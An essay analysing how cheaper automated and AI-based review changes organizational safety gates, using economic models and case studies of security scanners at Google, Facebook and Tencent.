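# How cheaper automated review changes safety gates inside organizations

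## Safety gates, the people who run them, and what cheap review changes

A safety gate is a point in a process that work may not pass without approval on safety, security or privacy grounds. Building inspectors and drug regulators run gates, and many companies run them on their own work. In software, the most common gate is code review. A programmer writes a change on a separate copy of the code and opens a pull request, which asks colleagues to review the change before it goes into the shared codebase. Software builds the program and runs the tests. Then a colleague reads the change, perhaps requires corrections, and must approve it before it can go in. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) reports a usual wait of between a few hours and a day. The questionnaire that Meta's product teams fill in for the company's product risk review is also a gate,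 though it is used to review planned features instead of code.

Safety gates used to take a lot of skilled people's time. Automated review, which ranges from scanners with fixed rules to AI models that read code or documents, has made much of the checking fast and cheap. An organization can now ask for more evidence before approval, add gates, or let its people gradually come to examine only what the tool measures. It can do several of these at once, so the bar for approval, the number of gates and their scope need separate names.

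The bar is the standard of evidence or quality that work must meet to pass. A team that starts requiring two approvals instead of one at the same gate has raised the bar. The number of gates is how many separate checks the work must pass, so a company that adds a privacy sign-off after code review has added a gate without changing the bar for code review. Scope is the kinds of fault that reviewers at the gate look for. If they used to ask whether a feature could hurt users and now check only for known security bugs, the scope has narrowed, even if they reject as many changes as before. A check can be blocking, meaning that work stops until it passes, or advisory, meaning that the check only reports what it finds.

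Review has become cheaper before. In 1976 Michael Fagan of IBM described formal inspections, in which a trained moderator led a small team through the code with checklists and nothing passed until they had verified every correction. Fagan reported that inspections could find up to 80% of errors before testing. Later researchers found that reviewers spotted most defects while preparing alone, so the meeting added little, and email and then web tools replaced it. Review then spread. Gousios and colleagues found that 75% of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub required peer review of every contribution, and Vasilescu and colleagues found automated build-and-test services on more than 90% of the projects they analyzed. In the history Kamalı and colleagues trace, review became more common and less formal each time it became cheaper. Open-source volunteers and the fashion for quick releases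 also encouraged these changes, so lower cost doesn't fully explain them.

### What each party wants from a gate

Four parties have a stake in a safety gate. The product team builds what goes through the gate, and its managers judge it largely on shipping. The gate owner, often a security, privacy or safety group, has the formal right to approve or refuse. It takes the blame if a fault gets through but receives little credit for approving quickly. Executives want to ship products and avoid scandals, and they can overrule either team. An outside regulator mostly sees documents and seldom the work itself. The public holds it responsible for harm but hardly at all for lost sales.

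Building sites, which run on permits, sign-offs and audits, provide some evidence of how these rewards work in practice. For *Decluttering Safety*, Lim, Lingard and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in Australian construction, including contractors, clients, regulators and union officials. One union representative said that companies judge site managers on productivity, not injuries, and thought that safety departments produce glossy procedures to justify their existence. An employers' representative attributed much of the paperwork to lawyers, because firms that fear prosecution want a document for everything. These are the opinions of a small group about a dangerous physical trade, and each speaker blamed someone else. Still, they suggest that gate owners have reasons for wanting visible gates that have little to do with whether the gates catch problems.

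### What a review costs

A review uses up money, time and goodwill. The money pays for the reviewer's hours or for the tool, but the delay can matter more than the fee. US federal agencies, for example, must write an environmental impact statement before any major action that affects the environment. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites a 2014 government report that put the average time for a statement at 1,675 days and the cost at between $250,000 and $2 million. For a large project, waiting four and a half years probably does more harm than the bill.

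Goodwill is harder to measure. It is the product team's willingness to treat the gate as worth satisfying and to tell the gate owner what it knows. A contractor interviewed by Lim and colleagues described how teams lose it. If a form for a half-hour job takes two days to come back, the contractor said, the worker does the job anyway and hopes nobody notices.

Automation reduces the expense of review most. It also shortens delays caused by the time a reviewer spends on a request or the time the request waits in an inbox. But O'Keefe and Frazier point out that it can't shorten tasks that inherently need human input, or waiting periods fixed by rule, such as a six-month wait before an AI developer may distribute the weights of its most advanced model. Goodwill could rise or fall, because an instant answer annoys people less than a two-day wait, but a stream of false alarms annoys them more.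 *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), a study of an AI review tool in 22 code repositories at the appliance maker Beko, raises the possibility that new problems such as false alarms offset the time saved.

Acting on what a review finds also takes time and money. Ohm (2025), a law professor, argues in *Toward Compliance Zero* that AI will push the cost of complying with regulations close to zero, but excludes from "compliance" the changes in behavior and design that a rule requires. The same distinction applies inside a company, where a two-dollar check may find a fault that takes a month of redesign to remove.

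### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A change has a 2% chance of containing a fault that would cost the organization $500,000, so the expected loss is $10,000. A human review costs $400 and catches 60% of faults of each kind. An automated check costs $2 and catches 80% of faults of the kinds it can detect. Those kinds make up half of all faults, so the check catches 40% overall.

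With human review alone, 40% of the expected loss remains, so the organization's total cost is $4,000 in expected losses plus $400 for review. With the tool alone, it is $6,000 plus $2. With both, the expected loss from faults the tool can detect falls from $5,000 to $400, because the tool misses 20% of them and the human misses 40% of those. The expected loss from faults the tool can't detect falls from $5,000 to $2,000, because only the human can catch them. Adding $402 for the reviews brings the total to $2,802.

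A product team might use its own budget and time for all reviews but bear only 5% of any loss, because customer support, the legal department, or whoever runs the product two years later bears the rest.

| Review | Cost to the organization | Cost to the product team |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | $500 |
| Human only | $4,400 | $600 |
| Automated only | $6,002 | $302 |
| Both | $2,802 | $522 |

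The organization should keep both the automated tool and the human review. The product team welcomes the tool and wants to drop the human review, and it can sincerely say that review is more efficient than ever.

This team disliked human review even before the tool arrived, because its expected cost was $600 with the review and $500 without it. The tool does change the incentive for some other teams. Without the tool, human review prevents $6,000 of expected loss, so a team that bears more than about 6.7% of losses saves more than the $400 it pays for the review. With the tool in use, human review prevents only a further $3,600, and the team's share has to exceed about 11.1%. A team whose share falls between those two figures used to benefit from human review and now has a reason to oppose it. For the organization as a whole, human review still prevents expected losses worth nine times its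 price.

Some of the assumptions hardly matter. If the human and the tool tend to catch the same faults, so that the human adds nothing in the detectable half, the cost of using both rises to $3,402, which is still the lowest of the four. The price of the tool also has little effect on what the organization ought to do. At $200 a check instead of $2, using both would cost $3,000. The price has much more effect on the politics of the gate, because at $200 a check the product team would pay $500 for the tool alone, exactly what it pays for no review, and would lose its enthusiasm for the tool.

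The assumptions that do matter are the team's 5% share, the size of the undetectable half, and the idea that people review just as well with a tool as without one. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, ran an experiment that bears on the last. They planted faults in short programs and had 29 developers write 72 reviews. Some reviews started from nothing, some from a ChatGPT review, and some from a list of every planted fault, which the researchers presented as machine output. The developers kept 89% of ChatGPT's points. Those given an automated review looked mostly at the code it flagged. They found more minor faults than developers working unaided, but not a greater number of serious ones, and they saved no time because they had to check each comment against the code.

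The ChatGPT in that experiment ran on GPT-4, which is far behind current models. But the perfect list drew attention in the same way and also saved no time, so a better tool may not solve the problem. The programs were 75 to 528 lines long, and a pointer might help a reviewer more in a huge codebase. The developers with AI help did not miss significantly more of the serious faults. The experiment shows that a list of faults draws reviewers' attention to what it contains, and how much harm this does depends on what the tool cannot detect. In the worked example, if the human's catch rate for the half of faults the tool cannot detect fell from 60% to about 28%, paying for both would cost as much as human review alone, so the tool would bring no net benefit.

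### More evidence before approval

The case for a rising bar is that organizations should buy more assurance when its price falls. In the example, a second automated pass costs $2 and prevents another $800 of expected loss, if its misses are independent of the first pass's. This lowers the organization's cost with automated checks alone from $6,002 to $5,204, and a third pass lowers it to $5,046. With five passes the cost is about $5,012, and each additional pass costs more than it saves.

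The product team puts up little resistance when a gate owner asks for more of the cheap evidence, because the team's own cost falls from $302 to $264 with two passes and $258 with three. The gate owner can then request things that product teams used to refuse as too slow, such as a full set of test logs or a written analysis of how an attacker might abuse the feature.

But the total never goes below $5,000, however many passes the organization buys, because that is the expected loss from faults the tool can't detect. The savings from extra passes also depend on each pass missing faults independently, which is a generous assumption for a tool run twice on the same code. If the second pass misses exactly the same faults as the first, the total is $6,004.

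Evidence that is easier to produce may also be worse evidence. When a risk analysis took an engineer three days, having one showed that an engineer had spent three days thinking about risk. A model can write one in a minute, so the document is now much weaker evidence that anyone has thought about the risk. In construction, standards rose a great deal on paper without AI, but a union representative told Lim and colleagues about 32-page safety statements whose contents were hard to remember after the first four or five pages.

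### More gates

A gate is worth having when it prevents more loss than it costs. At $400 a review and a 60% catch rate, human review pays for itself only on changes with an expected loss above about $667. The automated check pays for itself above $5. Many small changes have expected losses between those figures, and organizations used to have to either review them at a loss or leave them unreviewed. If each new check also runs in minutes, there is little reason for the usual complaint about delay.

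Legal scholars have made the same argument about regulation. Ohm makes the strongest version, arguing that the objection that a new rule costs too much to comply with will soon be obsolete, and critics will have to argue about whether the rule does any good. He finds that AI could wholly or partly automate every supposedly burdensome duty in the European Union's AI Act, since most of them consist of documenting, summarizing and assessing. But he also warns that lawmakers may write rules too complex for people to understand once machines handle compliance, and that duties requiring people to deal with one another, such as scrutiny by a board or consultation with users, will stay expensive.

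O'Keefe and Frazier expect compliance costs to fall in some cases, but they think more of those costs will remain than Ohm does. They also worry that a rule may take effect before there are tools that make it cheap to follow. They propose an "automatability trigger", a clause that keeps a law dormant until automation has made compliance affordable. In their sample text, a rule about dangerous AI models takes effect only after an official finds that there is an automated test that errs no more than 1% of the time in either direction and costs no more than $10,000 per model. They acknowledge that the risk the law is meant to address may arrive before the tool does.

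Automatability triggers were proposed for laws, and a company's internal gates are both easier to add to and easier to challenge. A gate owner can add a check by editing a configuration file, without persuading a legislature, but the product team can complain to an executive the same afternoon. The closest equivalent to a trigger inside a company is to run a new check as advisory, count its false alarms, and make it blocking only when they are rare enough.

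An error rate that is acceptable for one gate may be too high for twenty. If each of twenty gates wrongly stops 1% of sound changes, and their errors are independent, together they stop about 18%. Yet each gate owner can truthfully say that their own check wrongly stops very few changes.

Old gates also tend to stay. The people whom Lim and colleagues interviewed said that every incident adds a page or a checklist and nobody takes one out. A regulator explained that if a firm drops a procedure and an accident follows, someone will have to answer for the decision. One contractor described a company that tracked its vehicles live and was in constant contact with the drivers, yet still made them fill in the journey form that the tracking had made pointless. In another case, firms introduced a short hazard card because nobody read the long safety statements, but kept the statements. Eighteen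 interviews can't show how common this is, but they do show that firms can add an easier check and still keep the more laborious one.

### A narrower scope

In the worked example, it is sensible to drop human review for some changes. Once the tool is in place, human review is worthwhile only if it prevents at least $400 of loss from problems the tool misses, which requires a change with an expected loss above about $1,111. For changes with an expected loss between $667 and $1,111, the organization used to want human review and now should not. It knowingly gives up some scope there because it saves more on review than it loses from the extra problems.

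The worrying kind of narrowing happens without anyone choosing it. The classic account is Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), which starts from a dispute about paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favor of whatever the test covered. The standard economic models of the time had only one task and could not represent the opponents' point, so Holmstrom and Milgrom built a model with several.

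In the simplest version a worker divides effort between two tasks and only the first leaves a measurable trace, with some random error. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of *a* per unit of measured output. The best bonus is

a = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + r·s²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are what the employer gains from a little more effort on each task, *r* is the worker's dislike of risk, and s² is the size of the measurement error. The C terms describe how the worker's burden grows with effort. The important one is C₁₂, which is positive when work on one task makes the other more of a strain, as when both compete for the same hours. The formula then reduces the bonus, and the reduction is larger when the unmeasured task is worth more. If the unmeasured task is essential and the worker can shift effort freely between the two, the best bonus is zero, so the employer should pay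 a flat wage even though a good measure of the first task is available.

Automated review reduces s², the measurement error, for one class of faults, because its findings arrive already counted, dated and sorted by severity. A smaller error shrinks the denominator, which favors a stronger bonus. A manager who remembers this but forgets the subtraction in the numerator will set a target for closed findings. Reviewers will close many findings, but they will spend less time on questions that no tool counts, such as whether the product should have a given feature at all. The model assumes that somebody attaches a reward to the measure, but the reward may not be necessary, since the developers in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues followed the tool's pointers without a bonus.

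Holmstrom and Milgrom also propose giving easily measured tasks to one person, with strong incentives, and hard-to-measure tasks to another, with weak ones. This is one reason to have a separate gate owner. Because shipping is easier to measure than looking for trouble, a team that did both for a bonus would put its effort into shipping. The same logic suggests leaving the faults the tool can detect to the tool and telling human reviewers to ignore them. In the worked example, this catches more faults than having the human review everything only if the narrower focus raises the human's catch rate on faults the tool can't detect from 60% to above 72%.

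Goodhart's law describes a related failure. Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. The popular version is that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. In the multitask model, effort moves away from whatever isn't measured but the measure stays accurate, whereas Goodhart's law describes the measure itself becoming unreliable. Product teams learn which patterns trigger the scanner and avoid them, whether or not they remove the fault. Suppose this reduces the share of faults the tool can detect from half to 30%. The organization's cost with the tool alone rises from $6,002 to $7,602, even though the dashboard shows fewer findings.

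People also do this deliberately. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who in 1989 gave pupils the answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating. O'Keefe and Frazier warn that a malicious developer could use the scores from their automated test for dangerous AI models as a training signal to build the kind of model the test is meant to detect.

### Who really decides

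After these changes, the gate owner may still have the right to refuse on paper. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. Real authority depends on information. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but a superior who knows little about the matter does better to accept the subordinate's proposal than to guess, provided that their interests are not too far apart. In that case, the subordinate has real authority.

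In their model the superior becomes informed with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*, each at a cost that rises with effort. The superior's expected gain, before the cost of inquiring, is

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B.

Here *B* is the value of the superior's favorite project, and *α*, a number between 0 and 1, is the average share of that value that the subordinate's favorite brings. The subordinate has real authority when the subordinate knows and the superior does not, which happens in a fraction (1 − E)·e of cases. Anything that makes inquiry harder for the superior increases that fraction. Overload does this, and so does urgency, because a superior who would lose money by waiting makes only a cursory check.

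At a safety gate, the gate owner is the superior and the product team is the subordinate. Suppose the gate owner has 100 hours a week and a thorough review takes four, which is enough for 25 changes. If the product team starts sending 100 changes a week, the gate owner understands a quarter of them and signs the rest largely on the team's word, even though the organization chart hasn't changed. This is plausible because Kamalı and colleagues cite research in which AI assistants sped up individual coding tasks by more than half, and other work in which AI-written contributions needed more rounds of review than human ones.

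Automated review can increase or reduce the gate owner's real authority, depending on who receives the information. If the gate owner runs the tool and reads its raw output, inquiry takes less effort, *E* rises, and the gate owner regains control lost to overload. If the product team runs the tool, chooses its settings and forwards a summary, the gate owner learns only what the product team passes on. Aghion and Tirole show that a subordinate whose interests differ enough from the superior's will hold back information that would make the superior's inquiries easier. Whoever builds and tunes the tool may be a third party, who decides what counts as a finding without any formal right to approve or refuse.

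Having a well-informed gate owner also has a drawback. In the model, subordinates put less effort into finding things out when they expect the superior to overrule them. That result concerns the search for good projects, not for faults, so it applies to safety only by analogy. But a product team that expects a thorough scan at the gate may well check its own work less.

Real authority is difficult to measure from outside. One possible measure is the share of pull request approvals that reviewers give without a written comment, though silence may only mean that the change was fine. Counting refusals seems more direct, and Aghion and Tirole suggest something similar, with a correction for self-censorship, because subordinates don't propose what they know the superior will reject. A gate owner who almost never refuses anything may have lost control of the gate, or may control it so firmly that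 product teams withdraw doubtful work before it gets there.

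## Security scanners in software delivery

Software security has the longest record of how cheaper automated review changes a safety gate. Traditionally, a security team reviewed a product shortly before release and either approved it or sent it back. This worked badly once companies began releasing every week or every day, because the team had little time to examine the code. Software companies responded with DevSecOps, an extension of DevOps. In DevOps, the developers who write software and the operations staff who run it work closely together and release it through an automated process. DevSecOps adds security checks throughout that process instead of at the end. Scanners do most of the checking, and many of them use static analysis, which looks for faults in code without running the program.

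### How a change passes through the pipeline

Companies arrange the steps differently, but a change typically starts in the programmer's editor, where a plug-in may underline risky code as it appears. When the programmer saves the change to the project's history (a "commit"), a script can block it, for example if it contains a password.

Opening a pull request starts the main round of checks. Alongside the usual build and tests, a server runs several scanners. One performs static analysis on the new code, another checks the program's outside libraries against lists of known vulnerabilities, and others examine server configuration files. Findings above a chosen severity block the change, and the rest appear as comments beside the code. After a colleague has approved the change, the company may still scan the whole codebase nightly or weekly to find faults that entered the code before anyone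 had written a rule to detect them.

Someone has to choose the severity threshold, and someone has to be able to make exceptions. The simplest exception is an entry on an ignore list. *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools* (2026), a review of research on security scanners, reports that a developer usually investigates a finding, decides that it is false and adds its identifier to the list, after which the scanner no longer reports it. Some companies require a second person to check the decision. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes the process at the Chinese technology company Tencent, where the scanner is a gate within code review. A developer examines every alarm and must write down a reason for calling it false, and a different reviewer then checks the decision. If the two can't agree, it goes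 to someone more senior.

### How many firms do this

*Advancing DevSecOps in SMEs* (Cheenepalli, Hastings and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 405 people at small and medium-sized firms. 68% said their firm had fully implemented DevSecOps, 22% said it was doing so, and 10% said it had not started. The main obstacles were technical complexity (41%), cultural resistance (38%) and limited resources (35%). But the company that recruited the respondents screened out anyone without experience of DevSecOps, so 68% is almost certainly too high for such firms in general.

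The survey also suggests that "fully implemented" can mean little. Only 12% of respondents said that their firm scanned every commit, while 24% scanned daily and 37% weekly. A weekly scan can't stop a change that goes live before the scan runs, so many of these firms have a useful regular inspection but not a gate. Respondents were also more likely to judge their program by how often scans ran (53%) than by whether security incidents fell (44%). Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict that tying bonuses to scan frequency draws effort away from reducing incidents.

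Security was among the last things that even very capable software teams automated. DORA, a Google research program that surveys software teams, groups them by how quickly and reliably they deliver. In DORA's *Accelerate* (2019), 92% of the top group had automated their software builds, but only 31% had automated security tests. In the bottom group, the figures were 64% and 15%.

A survey by Black Duck, which sells security testing tools and so has an interest in the results, reports that 46% of organizations still rely mostly on manual work to bring new projects into security testing, and that 53% say security testing slows their releases at least moderately. The company concludes that developers feel more friction than security staff do, but the two groups report moderate or severe slowdowns at nearly the same rate (54% of developers and 52% of security staff). The gap is wider for those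 reporting any slowdown at all (88% and 79%).

### False alarms and silenced warnings

A scanner can't follow every path a program might take, so it simplifies, and a cautious one reports many faults that can't occur in practice. *Memoir* (2026) cites studies showing that often more than half of the warnings on real projects are false. At Tencent, Du and colleagues examined 433 alarms and found that 328 (76%) were false. Developers there spent 10 to 20 minutes on each alarm.

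A developer who dismisses every such alarm unread will be right three times out of four and save a good deal of time. This leads to alert fatigue, which makes people miss true warnings along with false ones. False alarms are a recurring complaint in more than two-thirds of the papers covered by *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools*. The next most common complaint, poor output, appears in about half as many, according to *On Improving the Adoption, Usability, and Retention of Static Application Security Testing* (2026).

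*Quieting the Static* (Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis, 2023) examined whether developers of open-source Java software silence scanner warnings mostly because the warnings are wrong. The researchers found 1,425 projects that referred to FindBugs or SpotBugs, two related scanners, and collected the instructions that told the scanners to suppress warnings. Settings files in 168 projects contained 8,298 of these instructions, and notes in the code of 91 projects contained another 2,943. The researchers then read a sample of about 350 of each kind to work out why developers had silenced the warnings.

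False alarms accounted for a minor share of the suppressions. A significant number of suppressions added technical debt, meaning shortcuts that make later work harder. Others resulted from misleading advice from the tool or a developer's mistaken assumption. A single line in a settings file can also turn off a whole category of warning, so a project can reduce what its gate checks without anyone discussing it.

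These were open-source projects, and a company with a security team might police its exceptions better. The count also leaves out warnings that developers ignored, since ignoring a warning leaves no record. Still, the count is a reason to be careful with the complaint about false alarms, because some of the warnings developers want to be rid of are correct.

### Google's limits on false alarms

Google tried three times to get its engineers to use FindBugs. In 2006 it began scanning the whole codebase every night and putting the results on a dashboard, which few engineers visited. Next, a small team sorted the findings by hand and filed bug reports. During a company-wide repair week in May 2009, engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings and filed reports on 1,746 of them, but fixed only 640. The third attempt posted findings as comments in code review. Google dropped it in 2011, partly because false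 alarms had made engineers lose confidence in it, and partly because each engineer could adjust the settings, so colleagues on the same project saw different findings.

*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes these failures and the rules that resulted. Its central idea is the "effective false positive", any finding that a developer sees but doesn't act on. Developers' responses therefore determine the tool's measured accuracy, and even a correct finding counts as a false positive if a developer takes no action because they didn't understand the message.

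The strictest rules apply to checks that stop a program from building. Such a check must produce no effective false positives, report only problems that are easy to understand and fix, and cover only correctness, not style. Before switching one on, the tool team fixes every existing instance of the fault in the codebase, so nobody is blocked by someone else's old mistake.

Checks that only comment during code review may have up to 10% effective false positives. They run on a platform called Tricorder, which puts "Please fix" and "Not useful" buttons next to each finding. If a check's "Not useful" clicks exceed 10% of its "Please fix" clicks, the Tricorder team disables it until its author improves it. In early 2018, reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" about 250 times. Sadowski and colleagues admit that one of them chose the 10% limit somewhat arbitrarily,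 though it matched other companies' limits.

These rules rescued static analysis at Google, but they also narrowed what it could block. Sadowski and colleagues acknowledge that many serious faults are impossible to detect without error or to repair mechanically, and so can't qualify for the strictest kind of check. A check that found one disastrous flaw for every five false alarms would fail both of Google's limits, though a gate owner who cared only about preventing harm might well want to keep it.

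### Facebook's two scanners

Facebook's best-known result is that developers fixed far more of a scanner's findings when they received them during code review. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) describes how the company first ran a static analyzer called Infer once a night over its Android code. The team picked 20 to 30 findings and assigned them to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. Almost none of them acted on the findings. The team then had Infer comment on each new change during code review, and developers fixed more than 70% of what it reported. The analysis and its false alarm rate, which the team had put at under 20%, were the same in both cases.

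Facebook's developers said that a report about old code forces them to drop what they are doing and reconstruct a different problem, and that it often concerns code they never wrote. Both explanations are convincing, but the comparison isn't clean, because the short nightly list contained old faults and the code review comments covered only new ones. Old faults have already survived testing and daily use, so more of them are harmless. Developers surveyed at Google called 74% of the issues caught at build time real problems, compared with 21% of those found in code already in the codebase. Some of the jump from near zero to 70% probably comes from the better list, but the failure of Google's dashboard suggests that timing also mattered a great deal.

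Facebook built a second tool, Zoncolan, specifically for security, and it shows more about who controls the gate. Its developers began with the security engineers' list of severe past bugs and asked how an analyzer could have caught each one. Zoncolan could scan more than 100 million lines of code in under 30 minutes and also checked every change.

A new Zoncolan rule first runs over the whole codebase, and only the security engineers see its alarms. They pass real faults to the product teams and report false alarms to Zoncolan's developers. Once a rule has proved reliable, it may start running on new changes. By 2019, about a third of the categories had reached this stage. An alarm on a new change goes to the security engineer on call, who can confirm it and block the change. For the most reliable categories, Zoncolan comments directly on the change without involving the engineer.

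Facebook could tolerate more false alarms for security than for ordinary bugs because experts filter the security alarms. Over six months, Zoncolan prevented 211 severe security problems in new changes and found 122 in existing code. It accounted for 43.3% of the severe security bugs that Facebook detected, more than either manual security reviews or outside researchers' reports. Distefano and colleagues counted about 11 bugs that Zoncolan should have caught but missed. That count includes only the kinds of bug for which Zoncolan had a rule, and only the cases that somebody else noticed.

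### Does outside approval prevent failures?

Many organizations also require a change advisory board, a committee outside the product team, to approve changes to running systems. These boards focus mainly on reliability, but the research on them is relevant to any sign-off by people outside the team.

DORA's 2019 survey found that respondents were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers if their organization required a board or a senior manager to approve significant changes. It found no evidence that organizations requiring such approval had fewer failed changes. DORA also hypothesized that slow approval leads teams to save up changes and release them in large batches, which are riskier, and its data supported this. It recommended that colleagues on the same team review changes, with the help of automated checks, and that the board become a "process architect" that helps teams improve how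 they work.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. DORA's performance score includes speed, so any gate that causes delay pushes a team toward the bottom group, whatever else the gate does. The causation may also run backward. DORA notes that organizations often add approvals after bad releases, and if so, troubled teams will have more approvals even where the approvals help. DORA also defines a "failed" change as one that causes trouble in service, so a change that runs normally but lets an attacker read users' messages doesn't count as a failure until someone discovers the problem.

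The 2019 report also probably contains a slip. It says that earlier research found heavyweight approval to be "negatively correlated with change failure rates", which would mean that heavyweight approval went with fewer failures, but the next paragraph contradicts this.

Other sources broadly agree that sending every change to a board achieves little. *The New Change Management*, from the analyst firm Forrester, reports no link between that practice and better availability or fewer failures, but a strong link between availability and effective change management overall. High Scalability's *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* (2023) cites a review by Britain's financial regulator of about a million changes, in which boards approved more than 90% of major changes and some firms rejected none in 2019. Aghion and Tirole's caution about self-censorship applies here, so the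 high approval rates don't necessarily mean that boards approved changes without scrutiny.

Later DORA publications have added to the 2019 finding without revising it. *Accelerate State of DevOps 2023* (2023) reports that teams with shorter code reviews had 50% better delivery performance. DORA's guidance page, *Streamlining change approval*, still relies on the 2019 result. It also recommends building security controls into the development platform instead of reviewing them by hand for each release, and picking out high-risk changes for extra scrutiny. The advice on high-risk changes leaves room for a gate, provided most changes don't have to go through it.

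### What AI has changed since

All of these findings are about fixed-rule scanners checking code written by people. AI has since increased the amount of code and made false alarms much cheaper to deal with.

The first effect puts pressure on whatever review remains manual. Baolin and Harvey's *Balancing AI tensions* draws on 1,110 comments from a 2025 survey of Google engineers. A common complaint was that an author can now produce a huge change quickly, while the reviewer must still check every line. DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) gives the example of a developer whose faster output piles up in front of a manual security review, and argues that testing and change approval must grow to match. DORA (2024) associated a 25% increase in AI adoption with only 3.1% faster code review and 1.3% faster approval.

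The study at Tencent measured the second effect. Du and colleagues gave the 433 alarms to language models and compared several ways of asking which ones were real. The best method, which Du had helped develop earlier, combined a model with conventional static analysis. It removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms and kept most of the true ones. Across all the methods, checking an alarm took 2 to 110 seconds and cost at most 12 cents. Checking all 433 by hand once would take 72 to 144 hours, while a model could do it for at most about $52.

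If the filter lost no true alarms, 6% to 16% of the remaining alarms would be false, down from 76%. That is close to the 10% that Google allowed for comments in code review, although Google measured whether developers acted, not whether the alarm was correct. So checks that companies once rejected as too noisy may now be usable, and scanners may again be able to usefully report a wider range of faults. The filtered alarms would still be far too inaccurate for Google's strictest category, which allows no mistakes.

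The methods did worst, however, on attempts to use a value that doesn't exist, a type of bug that made up about half of all Tencent's recorded warnings. *Memoir* warns that such filters often do worse on projects, scanners or kinds of fault that are new to them. A filter also does nothing about faults that the scanner never reported, and when it discards a true alarm, no developer sees it, whereas Tencent's manual procedure required two people to agree.

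AI can also review code, and at least one software company uses it for most of its code review. Baolin and Harvey would rather give the AI's comments to the author while they are still writing the code than to the reviewer afterward. They also suggest that organizations reconsider the purpose of the code review gate, and whether other techniques could serve part of that purpose.

### Guardrails or gates

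Many people in the industry think that security teams should stop blocking changes altogether. Evans (2025) argues for this in *Why Developer-First Security Is About Guardrails, Not Gates*, and credits the slogan in the title to the security specialist Jason Chan. Evans heads a company that sells scanners, so he is not neutral. His example is a possible vulnerability in an outside library. A gate blocks the merge even if the program never uses the vulnerable part, while a guardrail shows the same warning in the editor, explains the risk, and lets the developer decide.

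Evans argues that developers have good reason to resist security checks, because their employers judge them on the features they ship. Developers who are blocked over doubtful findings learn to work around the security team. Meanwhile the findings accumulate, and an engineer at a large bank once told Evans that clearing the bank's backlog would take more than 100 years.

The same incentives also weaken the case for guardrails. The team in the worked example, which bears 5% of its losses, has no financial reason to act on a warning about a $10,000 fault if the repair takes more than $500 of its time. Google's experience supports this. The team that maintained its C++ compiler found that developers ignored warnings, and had more success when it turned them into errors that broke the build. Sadowski and colleagues also observed that any false alarm gave developers a justification for doing nothing.

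Some of Evans's proposed measures of success are open to a similar objection. A company that switched off its checks would also see fewer delays and fewer requests for exceptions. He does include better measures, such as fewer security problems in live software.

The argument for guardrails is much stronger when they make the mistake impossible. Evans recommends approved libraries and templates that are secure unless someone deliberately changes them. When Facebook's engineers reviewed their list of severe past bugs, they found that the programming language or a secure framework now prevented most of them, without reviewers having to look for the bugs or developers having to read warnings. This kind of guardrail may be better because it removes the choice that Evans wants to leave to developers.

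The two camps are closer in practice than the slogan suggests. Evans's list of guardrails includes scripts that catch problems before a commit and automatically enforced policies, and either can stop a developer as firmly as a gate. Google blocks only when a check is almost never wrong. Both would accept an automatic refusal that is reliable and easy to resolve. They would disagree about serious faults that a scanner can only suspect, and for those a company needs a person with the authority to say no.

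### What became of the security team

Security teams have clearly gained coverage, since no group of engineers could have read every change to Facebook's 100 million lines of code. How the teams' veto changed depends on the company, and above all on who may suppress a finding.

| Organization | Who writes the rules | What can stop a change | Who can silence a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Engineers in many teams, within limits set by the tool teams | Build errors, and extra checks that a project requests | Developers as a group, through "Not useful" clicks |
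| Facebook (Zoncolan) | The tool's developers, with the security team | The security engineer on call | Security engineers, with the tool's developers |
| Tencent | The company's own scanner team | An alarm that nobody has reviewed | A developer, if a second reviewer agrees |
| Open-source Java projects | The scanner's makers | Whatever the project chooses | Developers who can edit the code or settings |

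Facebook's security team gained the most. It kept the right to block changes, helped write the rules, and no longer had to look at changes that raised no alarm. At Google, authority over ordinary checks spread much more widely. Of the 146 analyzers on Tricorder in January 2018, 125 came from outside the team that ran the platform. Sadowski and colleagues note that people often contribute a check after struggling with a bug of their own, so new checks tend to be ones that save developers time. That is a sensible way to choose checks for ordinary bugs but less suitable for security, where faults usually harm customers rather than the developers who wrote them.

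Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority applies even to the Facebook case. The engineer on call could block any change, but had limited time and relied on the alarms that reached the queue. The Zoncolan team and the security team decided together which rules ran on new changes, and often hid the less certain alarms to keep the queue manageable. Alarms left out of the queue went onto the list for the whole codebase, where a security engineer might find them after the change was merged.

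## A software company that moved code review to AI

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies an unnamed mid-sized software company as AI took over much of the reviewing that colleagues used to do. Scanners, by contrast, mostly took on checks that nobody had time to do by hand. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The company did not cap spending on AI tools and reached the target in the tenth month.

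Engineers at the company reviewed one another's changes, so the target measured the output of the same people who decided whether a change was good enough.

### How much AI raised output

The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Usage records from two AI coding tools, Cursor and Claude Code, show when each developer started using them. The main analysis includes only the 564 developers who were active for at least three months. According to the usage records, 451 of them started using AI and 113 never did.

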